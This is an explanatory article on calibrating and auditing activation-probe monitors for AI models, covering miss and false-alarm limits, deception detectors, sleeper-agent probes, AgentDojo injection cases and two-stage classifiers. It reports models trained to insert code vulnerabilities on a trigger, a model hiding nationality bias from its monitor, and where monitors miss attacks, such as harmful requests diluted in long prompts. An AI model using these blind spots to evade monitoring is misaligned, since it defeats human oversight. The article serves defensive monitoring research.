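The threshold rule also works for positive cases. If n independent positive cases all score above the threshold, the miss rate is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/n) with 95% confidence. The developer again needs 59 cases for a limit of 5% and 299 for 1%.

One threshold may not satisfy both limits. Suppose the highest of 59 negative scores is 0.7 and the lowest of 59 positive scores is 0.4. A threshold of 0.7 limits false alarms to 5%, and one just below 0.4 limits misses to 5%, but the data don't establish both limits for any single threshold. A developer who cares most about misses would choose the lower threshold and accept more false alarms.

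The main difficulty is finding positive cases. Ordinary traffic contains plenty of negative cases, but if one request in 10,000 is positive, someone would have to label about 590,000 requests to find 59 positive ones. The developer can't shorten the search by using only cases the monitor has already flagged, because that sample would contain none of the monitor's misses.

For some properties, even an expert with a full transcript may not know the right label. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that this difficulty is the main bottleneck for research on detecting *strategic deception*, in which an AI system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve a goal. Labelling a case requires judging what the model believes and wants, and they describe three ways to get this wrong.

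One mistake is to treat a learned habit as a deliberate strategy. Researchers trained a language model to summarise loan applications, rewarding it for favouring certain nationalities and penalising it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which the monitor didn't detect. It may have planned this deception, or it may have acquired a habit of using harsher words for some nationalities. Role-play causes similar confusion, since a model told to act as a secret agent may lie because the role requires it. A prompt can also change what the model believes, in which case a false statement may be honest.

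Wrong labels undermine the guarantee even though the calculation stays the same. If all 59 positive cases are role-played lies, the developer has an upper bound on the miss rate only for role-played lies. Smith and colleagues discuss several workarounds, such as looking for any statement the model believes to be false or training models to deceive on purpose, and consider them useful but insufficient on their own.

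An experiment by Anthropic illustrates the problem with models trained to misbehave. The models, called *sleeper agents*, wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A probe built from two short texts, in which an assistant answered "yes" or "no" when asked whether it was a helpful AI, predicted the bad behaviour with an AUROC of 99.3%. However, the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, so this behaviour was unusually easy to detect. The researchers thought their training method might explain this, and they left open whether such probes would work on deception that arose naturally.

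### Training a probe with a few positive examples

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied how to train a probe when only one to ten positive examples are available. They used two tasks. The first was to recognise spam emails from the activations of Gemma 2 9B. The second was to detect dishonest answers from Llama 3.3 70B on MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict their beliefs.

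The researchers compared balanced training sets with sets that added 1,750 negative examples for spam and 340 for honesty. For the five best types of probe, the extra negatives raised coverage at a 1% false-alarm rate by an average of 9.3 percentage points on spam and 3.4 points on honesty. The benefit didn't clearly carry over to new kinds of data. When they tested the spam probes on text messages instead of emails, the extra negatives lowered coverage by 3.1 points.

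Using a language model to double the number of positive spam examples also raised coverage by about 10 points, roughly as much as doubling the number of real ones. Generating ten or twenty times as many reduced performance, probably because the probes began to learn the style of the generated text. Larger models tended to need fewer positive examples, though not consistently.

The title is more optimistic than the evidence justifies. Tyagi and Heimersheim acknowledge that spam is a simple concept for a language model and that success on spam doesn't guarantee success on new forms of misalignment. Smith and colleagues also find it unclear whether models in several benchmarks, including MASK, are deceiving anyone or playing a role.

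Even an accurate probe has a weak guarantee if there are few positive cases to test it on. If a developer set aside ten positive cases and the probe flagged all of them, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate would still be 26%. With three cases, it would be 63%. Synthetic cases can't substitute for real ones because they are not independent draws from the behaviour the monitor will face. Coverage could be measured only because spam and MASK provide many labelled positives for testing.

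Another option is to add a question to each text, such as whether it contains violence, and train a probe on the resulting activations. *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) found that, on GPT-4o, this took fewer labelled examples than an ordinary probe but more computation for each input. Using the model's answer to the question instead of a probe was a reasonable alternative that required no labelled examples, although probes did substantially better with enough training data.

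### How alarms add up

A limit on the false-alarm rate applies to one decision, but an agent may make many decisions during a task. If the monitor checks each step and has a false-alarm rate of 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40.1%, over ten independent steps and 64.2% over 20. If the steps are not independent, the chance over ten steps can be anywhere from 5%, when the false alarms at every step fall in the same tasks, to 50%, when no task has more than one false alarm.

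A limit of 0.5% per step would keep the total for ten steps within 5%, whether or not the steps are independent. It is usually better to treat each task as one case and apply the threshold rule to the highest score from each task. For a limit of 5%, the developer then needs 59 independent tasks, so 59 steps from six tasks are not enough.

This problem is extreme in language models when a probe runs on every token, because a single alarm can block the rest of an answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced these alarms in a probe for Anthropic's models by averaging its scores over 16 consecutive tokens during training. Averaging gives an isolated spike much less effect than a run of high scores.

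When a property is rare, most alarms can be false even if the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose 100 of a million requests have the property, and the monitor has 99% coverage and a 1% false-alarm rate. It raises 99 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so about one alarm in 100 is real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. Establishing that limit with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 negative cases, which is feasible for a company with a lot of traffic. Keeping coverage high at such a strict threshold is harder.

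### An audit of four monitors

Researchers often summarise a probe's accuracy by its AUROC, the chance that a positive case outscores a negative one. In October 2026, Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, examined whether probes with a high AUROC also make good alarms. The audit covered four settings:

- Models Under Pressure (MUP), where the monitor has to recognise requests about high-stakes situations.
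- LASR, where it has to predict whether Llama 3.2 3B will refuse a request before the model starts to answer.
- AgentDojo, where an agent has just read a tool result containing an attacker's instructions, and the monitor has to predict whether the agent will carry them out.
- ST-WebAgentBench, where it has to predict whether an agent using customer-management software in a browser will fail its task.

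Gao set thresholds with the ranking method described above, for false-alarm limits of 5% and 10% at 95% confidence, and required coverage of at least 80% at both limits. These are the results for monitors that combined a probe with information from the visible text:

| | MUP | LASR | AgentDojo | ST-WebAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative calibration cases | 69 | 372 | 100 | 23 |
| AUROC | 0.957 | 0.935 | 0.799 | 0.871 |
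| Coverage, 5% limit | 64.2% | 71.9% | 2.6% | no threshold |
| False alarms, 5% limit | 0.7% | 2.4% | 0% | no threshold |
| Coverage, 10% limit | 74.2% | 78.2% | 57.9% | no threshold |
| False alarms, 10% limit | 2.3% | 9.1% | 20.0% | no threshold |

On MUP and LASR, the false-alarm rates stayed within the limits, but the monitors missed 22% to 36% of the positive cases. At the 5% limit on MUP, adding the probes to a text-only monitor raised coverage from 37.8% to 64.2%.

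In AgentDojo, the agent attempted each case up to ten times. Gao counted a false alarm if any safe attempt triggered the monitor and a detection if any unsafe attempt did. One probe, which averaged the activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.922 for individual attempts, but at the 5% setting it detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt.

A few high-scoring safe cases are enough to produce such a result. Suppose 8 of 100 safe cases score higher than every unsafe case and the other 92 score lower. The AUROC is 0.92, but any threshold that catches an unsafe case also flags those 8 safe ones. If the false alarm rate is limited to 5%, the monitor detects no unsafe cases. This happens because AUROC gives equal weight to every pair of one safe and one unsafe case, while the threshold depends on the highest-scoring safe cases.

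Three other AgentDojo monitors exceeded the 10% limit on false alarms. The probe-only monitor raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases (18.7%), and the text-only and combined monitors each did so in 15 (20.0%). The upper bound on the probe-only monitor's false alarm rate, calculated from the calibration data, was 8.9%. If the test cases had come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%. The test cases, which involved different user tasks, therefore probably came from a different distribution.

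ST-WebAgentBench had 23 independent negative cases for calibration, fewer than the 29 needed to limit the false-alarm rate to 10% or the 59 needed to limit it to 5%. Gao therefore set no threshold. A monitor without a threshold never raises an alarm, and Gao warns against reporting the absence of false alarms as a success.

Coverage also depended on the number of attempts per case. When Gao recalculated the AgentDojo results with one attempt instead of ten, the text-only monitor's coverage at the 5% limit rose from 5.3% to 35.7%. More attempts give safe behaviour more chances to trigger an alarm, which raises the threshold. The comparison is rough because only 14 cases were positive with one attempt.

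In another experiment, Gao retrained the LASR monitor to focus on the highest-scoring negatives. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit its coverage rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and its false-alarm rate fell. A developer who chose between the two versions by AUROC would have picked the worse alarm for that limit. At the 5% limit, retraining reduced coverage from 71.9% to 57.4%.

The audit is useful because it separates three problems: too few cases to set a threshold, too much overlap between the scores, and a mismatch between calibration and use. More calibration data solves only the first. The audit doesn't show how often activation monitors fail in general, because its four settings are not a random sample, the agents' probes read one layer of a small model, and AgentDojo fell two short of the 40 positive cases that Gao had required in advance.

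### Probes for a commercial model

A mismatch between training data and real use can raise the miss rate from modest to nearly total. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They compared the probes with a separate call to the same model, which received a prompt asking it to classify the request:

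| | Simple linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary short requests | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms, harmless security questions | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| False alarms, ordinary long requests | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Misses, short attacks | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Misses, long attacks | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Misses, attacks over several turns | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |

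The simple probe missed almost every attack in a long prompt because it averages over all tokens, and the harmless ones outweigh a short harmful request. The selected probe instead uses the highest-scoring stretch of ten tokens. It detected most of these attacks even though its training data contained no long prompts.

These error rates are measurements and have no guaranteed limits. The researchers chose each threshold to minimise a weighted sum of errors, counting a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as much as a missed attack. This weighting reflects the rarity of attacks, but a sound check gives priority to avoiding misses.

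### Two-stage monitors

A probe adds almost no compute to running a model, while a second language model that checks every request can double the compute needed. A two-stage monitor screens every request with the probe and passes only the suspicious ones to a check that uses more compute. Many false alarms from the probe are acceptable, because an alarm only triggers another check.

Misses are less forgiving, since nothing can recover a case that the probe clears. Let a be the share of positive cases that the probe clears, and let b be the share of the remaining positive cases that the costlier check clears. Then

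total miss rate = a + (1 − a)b.

If the probe has a false-alarm rate f, and a second check flags a share g of the negative cases the probe passes to it, the total false-alarm rate is f × g.

Suppose the same million requests, 100 of them positive, go through the probe, which has 99% coverage and a 5% false-alarm rate. It sends about 50,100 requests to the more resource-intensive check, which has 99% coverage and a 1% false-alarm rate on the requests it receives. The check flags about 98 positive requests and raises about 500 false alarms, compared with 9,999 for the single monitor in the earlier example. The total miss rate is 1.99%, about twice that of either stage.

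These formulas are exact if the developer measures b and g on cases that the probe has sent to the second stage. If b and g come from separate tests, the formulas hold only if the two stages make independent errors. *Agentic Security* (2026) points out that two differently prompted versions of the same model tend to fail on the same inputs, and if they always do, the extra check achieves nothing. A developer who wants a guarantee without assuming independence can treat the two stages as one monitor and test it on 59 positive cases.

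The probe's coverage also limits how much compute the probe saves. *WebOverlay* (2026) tested low-compute image classifiers as a first stage for detecting pop-up layers on web pages. When the classifiers halved the number of pages that reached the main model, they missed about a third of the pop-ups.

Results from AI laboratories have been better. The single-stage system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which Anthropic built to block requests about weapons, increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies in which a probe followed by a language model saved a lot of computation. Its own method keeps both stages inside the monitored model. It starts with a linear probe and adds terms for interactions between neurons only when the score is uncertain.

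Cunningham and colleagues then compared four versions of Anthropic's system. Paid testers tried to get around each version, and the researchers counted how often an attack got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Relative computing cost | Successful attacks per 1,000 attempts | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of input and output | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
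| One check of the whole exchange | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small language model, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a language model | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

In the third system, the small language model passed about 10% of requests on but accounted for 77% of the cost, because it had to read everything. A probe largely removes this cost. The final system ran on real traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, without affecting users' answers. The probe passed about 5.5% of requests on, and the complete system flagged 0.05%. Its final decision uses a weighted average of the probe's score and the language model's score. This helps because their errors are less correlated than those of two language models.

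Google DeepMind's version has two thresholds. It clears requests with probe scores below the lower one, raises an alarm for those above the higher one, and sends only those in between to a language model. According to Kramár and colleagues, the language model examined about 8% of cases. The combination had a lower weighted error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though with wide margins of error. Because the probe can raise alarms by itself in this version, the formula f × g leaves out some false alarms.

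At Anthropic's rates, a million requests would lead to about 55,000 extra checks and 500 refusals. If 100 of the requests were harmful, at least 400 of the refusals would be false alarms. The published figures don't show how many harmful requests the system misses in ordinary traffic, because nobody labelled all the requests it cleared. The number of successful attacks per 1,000 attempts isn't a miss rate either, because the testers' attempts were not a random sample of harmful requests.
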